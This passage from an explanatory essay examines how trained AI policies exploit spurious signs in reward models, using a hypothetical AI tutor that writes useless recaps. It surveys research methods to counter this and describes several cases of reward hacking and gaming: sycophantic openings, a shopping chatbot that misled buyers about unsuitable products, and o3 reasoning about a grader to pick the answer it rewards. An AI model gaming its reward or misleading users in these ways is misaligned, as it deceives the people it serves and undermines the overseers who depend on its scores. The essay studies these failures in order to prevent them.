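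The penalty persists because the tutor still omits recaps only when it doesn't have the file. If training made recaps equally common with and without the file, they would carry no information about it, and a refitted reward model would give them no weight. The same would happen if the tutor never had the file, because there would be no hidden difference for recaps to indicate. The prediction therefore applies only if the sign remains easier to produce, or otherwise more common, when the real cause is present.

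If the tutor writes a recap in every session, the new data can't show what a missing recap indicates. If the company pooled the new sessions with an equal number of early ones, the pass rate would be 64% with a recap and 48% without one, so recaps would still earn 16 points. If it used only the new sessions, the score for a session without a recap would depend on how the reward model extrapolated. Prelec and Bodner's argument about perfection also suggests that recaps might get longer, because once nearly every session has one, a long recap may be the only evidence left that the tutor had the file.

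Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse a similar problem for a bank, college or search engine that judges people by data they can manipulate. In their model, a person with natural behaviour η and gaming ability γ shows

x = η + mβγ,

where β is the weight that the evaluator puts on x and m is how easy x is to manipulate. If everyone has the same gaming ability, everyone's behaviour rises by the same amount. The evaluator can subtract that amount and recover η exactly, so refitting moves the baseline and leaves the weight at 1. The student who subtracted 10 seconds was in this position.

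If gaming ability varies, x becomes a less reliable guide to η and the weight falls. Suppose η and γ are independent and each have variance 1, and m = 1. If the current weight is β, a regression on the resulting data gives a new weight of 1/(1 + β²). An evaluator who starts at 1 and keeps refitting will get weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, settling at about 0.68. A single refit can therefore exaggerate how far the reward for a sign falls in the long run.

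Refitting also doesn't lead to the most accurate scores. Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight in this example is about 0.59, even though a regression on behaviour under that weight gives 0.74. The lower weight discourages manipulation, which makes the behaviour more informative.

### Cover letters after the arrival of AI

Employers seem to have started giving tailored cover letters less weight as a sign of a good applicant when AI made them easy to write. In April 2023, the job platform Freelancer.com gave workers on some membership plans a tool that writes cover letters tailored to each job. Employers couldn't see who used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million applications and found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch. It fell for letters written with and without the tool, and it fell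 further among experienced employers. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the platform's tool may not explain the whole change. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used a different measure of tailoring on the same platform and found that employers would pay considerably more for workers with customized applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards.

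These results support the prediction that evaluators reward a sign less once they see how people use it. They don't suggest that tailoring became compulsory, and in Cui and colleagues' data its correlation with job offers even fell below zero. We would expect roughly this from the tutor example if a sign became equally easy for everyone to produce. The tool improved tailoring most for workers who had tailored their letters least, so it reduced the difference that had made tailoring informative.

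### How to test the prediction

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model through four rounds, refitting the reward model each time with preferences about the latest policy's responses. A larger reward model stood in for the human raters. The gap between the proxy reward and the larger model's "true" reward narrowed over successive rounds, but some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Keeping the preferences from earlier rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

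This doesn't test whether signs become compulsory. The "true" reward depended only on the prompt and the response, so there was no unrecorded cause for a sign to indicate. Wolf and colleagues also measured total reward, not the reward for a particular feature.

A direct test could use simulated pupils, so that the real outcome is available in every round. The researchers would give the tutor the pupil's file in a random half of sessions and hide this from the reward model. They would make recaps useless, and give them a small cost so that the policy would have a reason to drop them. They could then compare three versions of the training:

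1. A frozen reward model scores the policy throughout.
2. The researchers refit the reward model to simulated exam results after each round.
3. They also refit it after each round, but a coin flip decides whether each session used for refitting has a recap.

In every round, researchers would record how common recaps are in the policy's ordinary sessions and how far the scores with and without a recap differ from the average. They would also delete recaps from finished transcripts and measure how much the score falls.

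With the frozen reward model, recaps should keep their full reward. With ordinary refitting, the score for a session with a recap should fall towards the average, but deleting the recap should still lower the score, so recaps should remain common. With the coin flip, recaps should stop affecting the score and the policy should stop writing them. If the policy also stopped writing them under ordinary refitting, the prediction would be wrong for this case, even though the conditions favoured it. The researchers would need to run several rounds, since the reward for recaps may swing before it settles.

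A fourth version could withhold the file from every session. Ordinary refitting should then remove the reward for recaps, as long as the company discards the early sessions and only some of the new ones include a recap.

### Where the comparison fails

The human model starts with a person who wants good news, but a policy can learn to produce signs of good outcomes without any such wish. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe how reinforcement learning changes a model's traits. In its simplest form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average equal to the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. In training, responses that gain probability correspond to organisms that leave more offspring. The equation's estimates closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues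 measured in language models. Recaps could therefore spread just because they appear in high-scoring responses, even if the reward model doesn't reward the recaps themselves.

Some policies seem to represent what a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a late training version of o3 for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. But they also note that a model can exploit its reward without reasoning about reward, through a narrow habit such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the paper's main result on the open model Olmo 3 and found no effect, so reinforcement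 learning doesn't always make models more responsive to graders.

When a reward model is refitted, it matters whether the policy reasons about its grader, because a policy that writes recaps out of habit would respond to the new reward model only after further training.

A person interprets their own behaviour, whereas a trained policy's behaviour is interpreted by a separate reward model. The person can become suspicious, as some students may have done when their random guesses kept seeming to come true, but a frozen reward model gives the thousandth recap the same credit as the first. However, developers can inspect and replace a reward model, which nobody can do with the part of a person that interprets their actions.

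People usually sacrifice more to produce a sign than a policy does. The cold-water students bore extra pain, while the AI tutor's recap only takes a few more words and incurs a small penalty for drift. The human model predicts more signalling when it requires less sacrifice. Prelec and Bodner cite an experiment in which people who thought themselves insufficiently altruistic made relatively more generous pledges if they were unlikely to have to pay. Based on sacrifice alone, a policy should produce signs more readily than any of the students did.

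Precise feedback seemed to prevent self-deception in Sloman and colleagues' experiments, but an exact score also makes it easier to train a policy to do whatever raises the score. More precise feedback helps only if it measures the outcome more accurately.

Some psychologists would question the human side of the comparison. Wolff (2025), in *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind*, argues that apparent self-signalling in laboratories is a habit of looking after one's reputation. If Wolff is right, people's behaviour was shaped by how others interpreted it rather than by how they interpreted it themselves. This would make people more like policies in one respect, since a policy also keeps habits from training when no reward model is scoring it.

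Whether or not Wolff is right, people, policies and Stein's managers can all gain from behaviour that changes an inference about a hidden cause without changing the cause itself. The prediction about refitting requires only this shared incentive and the assumption that signs remain more common when the cause is present. The shared incentive gives no reason to expect a policy to feel reassured by its recaps or to deny that it writes them for reward.

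## Reward models built to ignore signs

Refitting lowers the reward for a sign only after a policy has learned to produce it. Researchers have also tried to build reward models that never reward the sign. Comparisons between responses may not show which features are signs, so most of these methods add information from other sources, and the quality of that information limits how good the reward model can be.

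The goal has an exact form. Let T be a prompt with its response, Z a feature such as length, and T(z) the version of T that would exist if Z had the value z. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′.

In the tutor example, this means that adding or deleting a recap, while changing nothing else, doesn't change the score. RATE checks for a similar property in a finished reward model. The methods below try to train reward models to ignore such changes.

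### From length to shuffled prompts

Length was an early target because long responses often win comparisons and length is easy to measure. A 2024 method called ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, one that follows length and one that is unrelated to it, and uses only the second to train the policy. ODIN does not address bold type, emojis or stock opening phrases.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to deal with all such features at once. They proved that ordinary preference data can't always reveal whether a feature affects raters' choices. In their proof, the feature and real quality always vary together, as recaps and reviews of mistakes did in the earlier example.

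Their remedy borrows responses from other prompts. Suppose the data contain questions about photosynthesis, French verbs and mortgages, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The method adds two kinds of comparison to the photosynthesis question:

- Either response about photosynthesis beats any response about verbs or mortgages.
- A response about verbs ties with a response about mortgages.

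The off-topic responses may be long or full of bold text or emojis, but none of this helps them win. Adding the extra comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with each reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, the length-corrected win rate was 52.5% with the new reward model and 33.5% with the old one.

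However, the ties only train the reward model not to reward style in off-topic responses. It could satisfy every tie and still give a bonus for bold type in on-topic responses, which are most of what a policy will write.

### Crome's rewritten answers

Srivastava and colleagues add comparisons between on-topic answers that differ in one quality. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. For each question, a language model lists five attributes that matter in an answer, and the elements of an answer that strengthen or weaken each one.
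2. It rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute, or the chosen answer to worsen one, and tries to leave everything else alone.
3. A further prompt asks a language model whether the rewrite changed only its target.
4. Crome also takes pairs of answers to the same question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
5. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and Crome keeps those that it gets wrong or is unsure about.

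Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 comparisons and finished with about 3.5 times as many.

In one example from the Crome paper, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The language model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the qualities of a good answer. The chosen answer explains that greenhouse gases trap heat. The language model then writes a less accurate version, which says that the gases "make the sky brighter", and the reward model learns to prefer the original. To make a neutral pair, Crome could attach the same two answers to a question about boiling an egg. Neither answers that question, so they tie, even though one is more accurate about the climate.

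Let Δ be the difference between the two scores. For a pair with a winner, the loss is the usual −log σ(Δ). For a tie it is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when the scores are equal. It is then 0.69, and it rises to 1.13 if either answer leads by two points.

Nobody has to list the signs, because the rewrites target only the supposed causes. The unrelated question makes every difference between two answers irrelevant, including differences nobody has noticed. To support this, Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of signs.

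The theorem, though, describes a regression on the rewritten pairs alone, where signs never vary and so get no weight. Crome also trains on the original comparisons, where signs still help predict the winner. In the tutor example, a rewrite might add practice to a session and leave the recap unchanged. The faulty predictor, 2C + 2S, already scores the session with more practice higher, so training on this pair would not lower the weight on recaps.

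The ties have to do that job, and they have the same loophole as before. Srivastava and colleagues write that ties teach a reward model to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant". Even so, adding any kind of tie they tried gave better results than using the rewritten pairs alone.

The theorem also assumes that changing a cause leaves the signs unchanged. In the global-warming example, the rewrite that made the rejected answer more accurate also made it longer. It also removed a confusing reference to a missing table, which the language model had classed as a matter of clarity and format. The check still passed this rewrite but rejected another.

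A wrong list of causes would do more damage than an untidy rewrite. Suppose the language model lists a clear recap at the end as a cause of good tutoring, as many people would. It would then delete the recaps from good sessions and label the results as worse. The new pairs would differ in little except the recap, so they would train the reward model to favor recaps even more directly than the company's logs did. If the list omits a real cause, such as giving pupils time to think, none of the rewritten pairs will be designed to reward it. In the abstract of the published version, Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this dependence by describing the attributes as ones that are causally relevant, "or the oracle deems to be", where the oracle is the language model.

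In the global-warming example, the chosen answer claims that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, but cleared land usually reflects more. Crome still uses this answer as the accurate one.

Crome did well on benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of three reward models built on the same 9-billion-parameter language model. The reworded benchmark includes changes such as paraphrases, typos and irrelevant text.

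| Test | Ordinary | Shuffled prompts | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons from the training dataset | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Reworded RewardBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Crome was slightly less accurate on data like its training data. We would expect this from a reward model that ignores signs, since signs predict the preferred response in that data.

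Srivastava and colleagues used Crome to choose the best of up to 32 responses, but did not train a policy against it. When the reward models chose from 32 responses, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better in 45% of cases and the ordinary reward model's better in 22%. Crome also chose correct answers to school maths problems more often.

The results on harmful requests are more mixed. Crome was safer than the ordinary reward model, but with both models, attacks succeeded more often when there were more responses to choose from. When each model chose between two responses, attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time with Crome and 32.8% with the ordinary model. With 32 responses, the rates were 39.4% and 42.1%.

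### Penalising a named sign

A designer who already suspects a particular sign can target it directly. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty to enforce statistical independence between the score and the sign. The paper settles for this weaker condition because true counterfactuals are hard to obtain, since it is difficult to say what a 100-word response would have been at 50 words.

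To do this, they sort responses into bins, for instance by length, and minimize

preference loss + λ Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′),

where the sum runs over pairs of bins and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. It considers many functions of the score and finds the one whose average differs most between the two bins. If the distributions are identical, it is zero. A "conditional" version of the method applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

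Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary for invariance in their causal model but doesn't guarantee it. The tutor example shows how much this can matter. With both recaps (S) and punctuality (P) in the data, the ordinary regression gave 2C + 1.2S + 1.2P. The most accurate linear score that is independent of recaps is

2C + 1.2P − 0.8S.

Tutors who recap a lot are also more punctual, and the negative weight on recaps exactly cancels that correlation. The score now satisfies the independence condition, but deleting a recap raises the score. An AI tutor trained on it would avoid recaps and try to look punctual. If recaps helped pupils a little, the penalty would make the tutor worse.

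The penalty can also rule out a correct reward model. If conscientious tutors set more practice and also write more recaps, the true causal value, 2C, is higher in sessions with recaps. A reward model can then satisfy the penalty only by getting the value of some sessions wrong. As Veitch and colleagues point out, the right statistical condition depends on how the correlation arose.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on policies after reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response in 80% of comparisons and the rejected response in the other 20%. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. When the policy was trained with an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and its conditional version reduced it to 19.8%. They call the phrase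 sycophantic, but the user suggests the correct answer in their prompts, so the phrase was true. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can weaken a habit planted in the training data, but it doesn't test whether the penalty stops a model from agreeing with mistakes.

In another experiment, the policy had to classify reviews as positive or negative. The researchers had altered the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular subject, such as food. On restaurant reviews, accuracy was between 59% and 79% with the ordinary reward model, and the conditional penalty raised it to 97% or more in every test. On film reviews, the conditional penalty lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%. A designer would therefore have to know which penalty suits the data, or have correct answers to test both against.

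The results on length are harder to interpret. As the penalty grew stronger, the reward model ranked shorter responses higher. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the bias towards length shrank, but a new bias against length, like the −0.8 in the tutor example, would look similar.

### Splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tries to avoid naming either the signs or the causes. An ordinary reward model first turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h, and then computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The factored model, proposed in January 2026, turns h into two lists, one meant for causal factors and one for non-causal factors. The score depends only on the causal list. Training combines several aims:

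- The causal list should predict which response raters chose.
- It should otherwise retain as little information from h as possible.
- The two lists together should allow a decoder to reconstruct h, so that the information left out of the causal list goes into the other one.
- The non-causal list should be useless for predicting raters' choices.

For the last aim, a small adversary network learns to predict the choices from the non-causal list. A technique called gradient reversal flips the training signal before it reaches the part of the model that produces the list, so that part learns to produce lists that make the choices harder to predict.

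This probably doesn't separate causes from signs. The training labels contain only raters' choices, so the two lists separate what predicts those choices from what doesn't, and signs predict them too. Recaps made the company's predictor more accurate, so the same kind of training would put them in the causal list, and the adversary would help remove them from the other. Limiting the information in the causal list may remove signs that predict very little, but it would remove weak causes just as readily.

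The factored model nevertheless did well in a test with a planted sign. The researchers trained reward models on data in which they had added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of chosen and rejected responses alike. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points and the factored model's by only 1.7. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but doesn't split it, lost 4.0 points, so the limit on information may explain much of the benefit. Nothing obvious in the training objective would make the model ignore a phrase that predicts raters' choices so well, and the same robustness might not extend to other signs.

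The maths experiments provide better evidence, because the researchers trained policies by reinforcement learning and checked the policies' final answers. The table shows averages for two sets of maths problems. GoalRM, another earlier method, trains the reward model to represent the goal of a response and doesn't separate causal from non-causal factors.

| Reward model | Comparisons ranked correctly | Policy's answers that were correct |
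|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| Factored | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM ranked comparisons almost as well as the ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with it ended up far worse than it started. For the factored model, predicted reward and real accuracy moved together throughout training. But GoalRM achieved most of the factored model's improvement without a causal split, so the split can't explain all of it.

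### Relevance, reasons and known tricks

Other work from 2026 looks for the missing information in the prompt, in raters' explanations, or in examples of past failures.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a good response reveals what the prompt asked for. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response, using four responses to each prompt so that shared content matters more than individual style. If s is the reconstruction error, the final reward model behaves like an ordinary one with a deduction:

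new score = ordinary score − k × s.

The decoder favoured an original response over a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. But it did no better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones, so it seems to measure relevance rather than quality. Adding it raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, although accuracy on safety questions fell slightly because a proper refusal can look off-topic. When the reward model chose the best of eight responses, the length-corrected win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%. Lu and colleagues warn that the method may reward on-topic answers that are false. The method might also reward recaps, since a recap repeats what the session was about.

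Raters can also say why they chose a response. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is always red in the training data, the reward model can't tell whether size or colour matters. Hwang and colleagues let the rater add "because the cube is larger". A language model turns this reason into a vector ψ, and the reward model represents the robot's attempt as a vector φ. The part of φ that points in the direction of the reason is

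φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ.

Training makes this part of φ account for the rater's choice. In the stricter version of the method, training also pushes the rest of φ to contribute equally to both attempts' scores.

The researchers then swapped the colours. When trained on four tasks using camera images, the ordinary reward model ranked 53% of attempts at the picking task correctly, compared with 96% for the model given reasons. In a simpler version without images, a model given reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons scored 78%, compared with 54% for an ordinary model trained on that task alone. Policies trained with the new rewards also completed more tasks in simulation.

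These reasons came from the researchers' own task definitions and reward formulas, so they were much more reliable than a person's might be. Raters don't always know why they prefer something. A rater who sincerely answered "because it ends with a recap" would steer the reward model towards the sign. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect.

*HARVE* (2026) repairs existing reward models without retraining them. It compares good responses with "hacked" versions, finds the directions in the model's internal representation that distinguish them, and removes those directions from the weights that produce the score. The paper also introduces a benchmark of 1,203 such pairs, covering 13 kinds of hacking. Tests of eight reward models found severe failures on some kinds. The edit made those models more robust and preserved their general ability. The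 method needs examples of each kind of hacking, so it is best suited to signs that are already known.

### What makes a rater approve

In these papers, a "cause" is something that makes a rater approve, which is the most that causal inference could recover from data on raters' choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conditions, for example, are for learning what makes a rater approve.

Most of the methods also overrule the raters. Liu and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which style may or may not influence the rater's choice, and say that a reward model should behave as if it doesn't. They add ties to the data, in which bold type never wins, without testing whether raters like it. Wang and colleagues draw an arrow from the sign to the rater's choice and treat that influence as bias. They explain in a footnote that "true" causality means whatever the user believes to be true. Crome's prompt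 asks the language model which attributes are needed "to rate an answer", not which ones affect what happens to the reader afterwards.

So in most cases a "causal" feature is one that somebody thinks should count. Miller and colleagues' theorem helps explain why, since it implies that designers can't generally get the causal knowledge they need from observational data alone. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, describes a simulation in which a statistical correction reduces the reward for length to almost nothing, but the simulation's designers had already decided that length had no effect.

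One defence of learning what makes raters approve is that preference training is supposed to produce responses that people prefer. For a joke or a birthday poem, there may be no further outcome to care about. If readers enjoy lists, a list improves the response for them, and a designer who removes the reward for lists puts personal taste ahead of theirs. Finding the true causes of approval is also useful. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, it would stop a reward model from rewarding jargon in responses to lay readers just because experts like it.

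The defence fails when the rater is also judging by signs. Suppose experienced teachers rate the tutoring sessions. They have noticed over the years that good tutors write recaps, and their approval is 2C + 2S. If the company adds recaps to sessions at random, approval really does rise by 2 for each unit, so the recap is a true cause of approval:

E[approval | do(C, S)] = 2C + 2S

E[exam gain | do(C, S)] = 2C.

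A model that perfectly captures what causes these teachers to approve has the same weights as the company's confounded predictor of exam gains, so an AI tutor trained on it would write just as many useless recaps. Better causal inference about the ratings can't help, because the error comes from the teachers' beliefs rather than the statistics.

Overruling the teachers could help, but only if the decision rests on better information about what makes tutoring effective. A designer who had seen the results of a trial could safely tell the reward model to ignore recaps. A language model asked to list the qualities of good tutoring probably learned them from people like these teachers, and may well make the same mistake.

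### Tests on trained policies

The table compares how far researchers tested each method on policies after optimization. HARVE is not included because its main results concern reward models.

| Method | Where the causal information comes from | How the policy was optimized | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled prompts | Which prompt each response answers | Training on comparisons | A language model's verdict |
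| Crome | A language model's list of attributes | Choosing the best of up to 32 responses | Correct maths answers, harmful responses, GPT-4's verdict |
| Independence penalty | A sign named by the designer | Reinforcement learning | Correct review labels, use of a planted phrase, other automated tests |
| Factored model | Nothing beyond the comparisons | Reinforcement learning | Correct maths answers, a language model's verdict |
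| Prompt reconstruction | The content of the prompt | Choosing the best of eight responses | A language model's verdict |
| Raters' reasons | Reasons attached to the comparisons | Reinforcement learning on recorded attempts | Task success in simulation |

Choosing the best of a few responses is a much weaker test of a reward model than reinforcement learning. The policy doesn't change, so it can't drift towards responses it would almost never have written before. Having a language model judge the responses is also a weak test, since the judge may give high scores to the same signs as the reward model.

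Four of the six methods have some evidence from correct answers or completed tasks, which is better evidence than a benchmark score. But a program can check those results directly. Learned rewards matter most for outcomes such as learning or health, which arrive late and depend on things that nobody recorded, and none of the experiments in the table measured such an outcome.

The simulated-pupil experiment proposed earlier would allow a fairer comparison if researchers trained one policy against each type of reward model. They should also include a second sign that nobody has named, such as punctuality. An independence penalty on recaps might then seem to work until researchers checked the simulated exam results.

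## Remedies that change the data and the feedback

The company can't tell from its logs whether recaps help pupils, so it has to either trust somebody's opinion or collect different data. Collecting better data takes time or money, and some substitutes that take less can mislead.

### Randomizing the sign

Suppose the company decides at random how much recapping takes place in a share p of its human tutors' sessions, keeping the mean and variance of recaps as they were. In those sessions, recaps carry no information about conscientiousness. If the company pools all its sessions and refits the predictor, the covariance between recaps and exam gains falls from 3 to 3(1 − p). The variance of recaps is still 1.5, so their weight becomes

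3(1 − p) / 1.5 = 2(1 − p).

With the separate costs from the original example, the AI tutor adds recaps until 0.25·S equals this weight, so S = 8(1 − p).

| Sessions used to fit the predictor | Weight on recaps | Recaps chosen, S | Predicted gain | Real gain | False share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomized sessions | 2 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 80% |
| 10% randomized | 1.8 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 4 | 76% |
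| 50% randomized | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 90% randomized | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 4 | 4% |
| Randomized sessions only | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0% |

The real gain stays at 4 because recaps don't displace practice in this version. If the tutor had a fixed amount of effort, recaps would displace practice, and randomizing half the sessions wouldn't help the pupil at all. A unit of effort would still earn 4 points from recaps and only 2 from practice, so the policy would put all its effort into recaps. It would switch to practice only when p exceeded three quarters.

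Pooling therefore wastes much of the experiment. The company should estimate the weight on recaps from the randomized sessions alone, which doesn't require a huge number of sessions. With 600, the standard error of the weight is 0.1 if conscientiousness is the only source of noise, and somewhat larger otherwise. An error of 0.1 would lead the AI tutor to add or drop 0.4 units of recapping, compared with the 8 units it added before.

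However, randomizing recaps requires tutors to comply, and some pupils get sessions that their tutor would have run differently. It also leaves other signs in the data. If the transcripts show punctuality as well, its weight rises from 1.2 to 2 once recaps are random, as it did when the company deleted the recaps. The company can randomize several features in the same sessions, but someone has to list them, and some features, such as a tutor's patience, can't be assigned.

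Random actions may also fail to produce the most informative cases. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) imagine someone who learns to predict sunrise from a rooster's crow. Moving to a place without roosters would show that the sun rises without the crow, but random behaviour rarely takes anyone that far. In one of their environments, each extra step needed to reach the state that reveals the error roughly halves the chance of getting there by random actions.

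The method fits a causal model and then rewards an agent for testing the model's suspect links, for instance by making a supposed cause high and its supposed effect low. It then refits the model to the results and repeats. In a small grid world, this produced better causal models than random play did. The company could similarly ask human tutors to write recaps without reviewing any mistakes, a combination the tutors might never produce on their own.

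### Showing evaluators what happened next

Rewarding a policy for observed results removes the incentive to produce signs that don't improve those results, but the results may take months to arrive. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by simulating the results and showing them to evaluators before they give their judgement.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a shopper who was choosing between three products. The chatbot had a table of the products' features, and the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations. In the ordinary version, it chose the better conversation immediately after deciding what to buy. In the hindsight version, it first received information about the outcome, such as whether the product met the shopper's requirements. Each version used 10,000 comparisons for training.

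The researchers scored the real outcome as 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for a Llama-2-7B chatbot after reinforcement learning, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction | Average real outcome |
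|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something unsuitable. Nearly all of them were delighted, because the chatbot had told them the product was what they wanted.

The researchers then tested a different chatbot, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people gave almost the same ratings to the version trained on immediate feedback (3.74 out of 5) and the one trained with hindsight (3.69). Once buyers learned whether their product was suitable, the average ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, respectively. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

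Hindsight helps only with the consequences it reveals. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a suitable one for $950 and didn't mention another for $770. The customer got adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome didn't reveal the overpayment.

Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the shopping simulation needn't encourage deception, because the simulator needs only the purchase and the table of features, not the chatbot's messages. In tutoring, however, a simulator would have to use the session to predict what a pupil learned. If it wrongly treated recaps as helpful, simulated pupils would do better whenever the tutor wrote one, and the policy would again earn rewards for recaps.

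### Refitting to the policy's own responses

The company can also collect sessions by the trained AI tutor and refit the predictor to them, without changing what its human tutors do. This can correct errors that arise only in sessions unlike those in the original data, such as a high score for a very long recap. If the new labels are exam results, refitting also removes the confounding by human tutors' conscientiousness. However, the self-signalling model predicts that signs may become compulsory if the AI tutor has information that the predictor lacks. Refitting to ratings from teachers who like recaps would only reproduce the old reward for recaps.

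In the iterated training that Wolf and colleagues studied, most methods gained little after the third round. Restarting from the original policy in each round was reliable, but policies that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Pooling the data from every round worked best in their study, but in the tutor company's case it would bring back some of the reward for recaps.

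Refitting may also replace one sign with another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes policies trained for clinical counselling and creative writing. With an ordinary reward model, the counselling policy's score on a separate benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, although the predicted reward kept rising. By the end of training, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". Almost all of the writing policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. When the researchers retrained a reward model on the bad habits they found, the policy still exploited it, mostly through different habits.

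Their alternative is to add penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to favour. A second model then checks every new response for the behaviours on the current list, and the reward becomes

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed behaviours present.

The counselling policy trained this way finished at 3.80 on the benchmark, compared with 3.37 without penalties. The writing policy finished at 60.5, compared with 54.8. However, the habit of starting with "Okay" spread as it had before until a penalty covered it. The method depends on what a language model classifies as undesirable, so it would not penalize recaps if the model classified them as good teaching. The benchmarks assess conversations and stories, and can't show whether the counselling would help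 real patients.

Maintaining the data and feedback takes continual work. *SimHack* (2026) describes the usual cycle as finding a hack, repairing the training and monitoring for new hacks. It notes that review and repair can remain a bottleneck even after a hack is detected. It uses a few reference runs to predict when hacking will become dominant under other training settings, before those settings are run in full. In its coding experiments, a higher initial rate of hacking didn't necessarily mean an earlier onset.

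### Assuming the worst about logged data

Sometimes the logs are all there is. A learner can then allow for hidden confounding by working out the range of effects that the logs permit. The average outcome if everyone took action a has two parts:

E[Y | do(a)] = P(a) × (average outcome of those who took a) + (1 − P(a)) × (average outcome the others would have had if they had taken a).

The logs show the first average but not the second. Replacing the unknown average with the worst possible outcome gives a lower bound, and replacing it with the best gives an upper bound.

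In the earlier example of the team whose records omit injuries, half of all attacks end in a shot and half in a pass. The logs show goals from 64% of the shots and 26% of the passes. The scoring rate would lie between 32% and 82% if every attack ended in a shot, and between 13% and 63% if every attack ended in a pass. The true rates are 40% for shooting and 50% for passing. A learner that picks the action with the higher lower bound is guaranteed a scoring rate of at least 32%, but it will shoot, which is the worse action. With only two actions, the ranges always overlap, so the logs can't prove that either is better.

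Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the lower bound to sequences of decisions. They modify deep Q-learning, a standard method that uses a neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each action. For situation s and action a, their estimate is

Q(s, a) = P(a | s) × (logged reward + γ × value of the logged next situation) + (1 − P(a | s)) × (lowest reward + γ × value of the worst next situation).

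The logged terms are averages over the times the demonstrator took the action, and γ discounts later rewards. For the times the demonstrator did something else, the method assumes that the action would have earned the lowest reward and led to the worst next situation.

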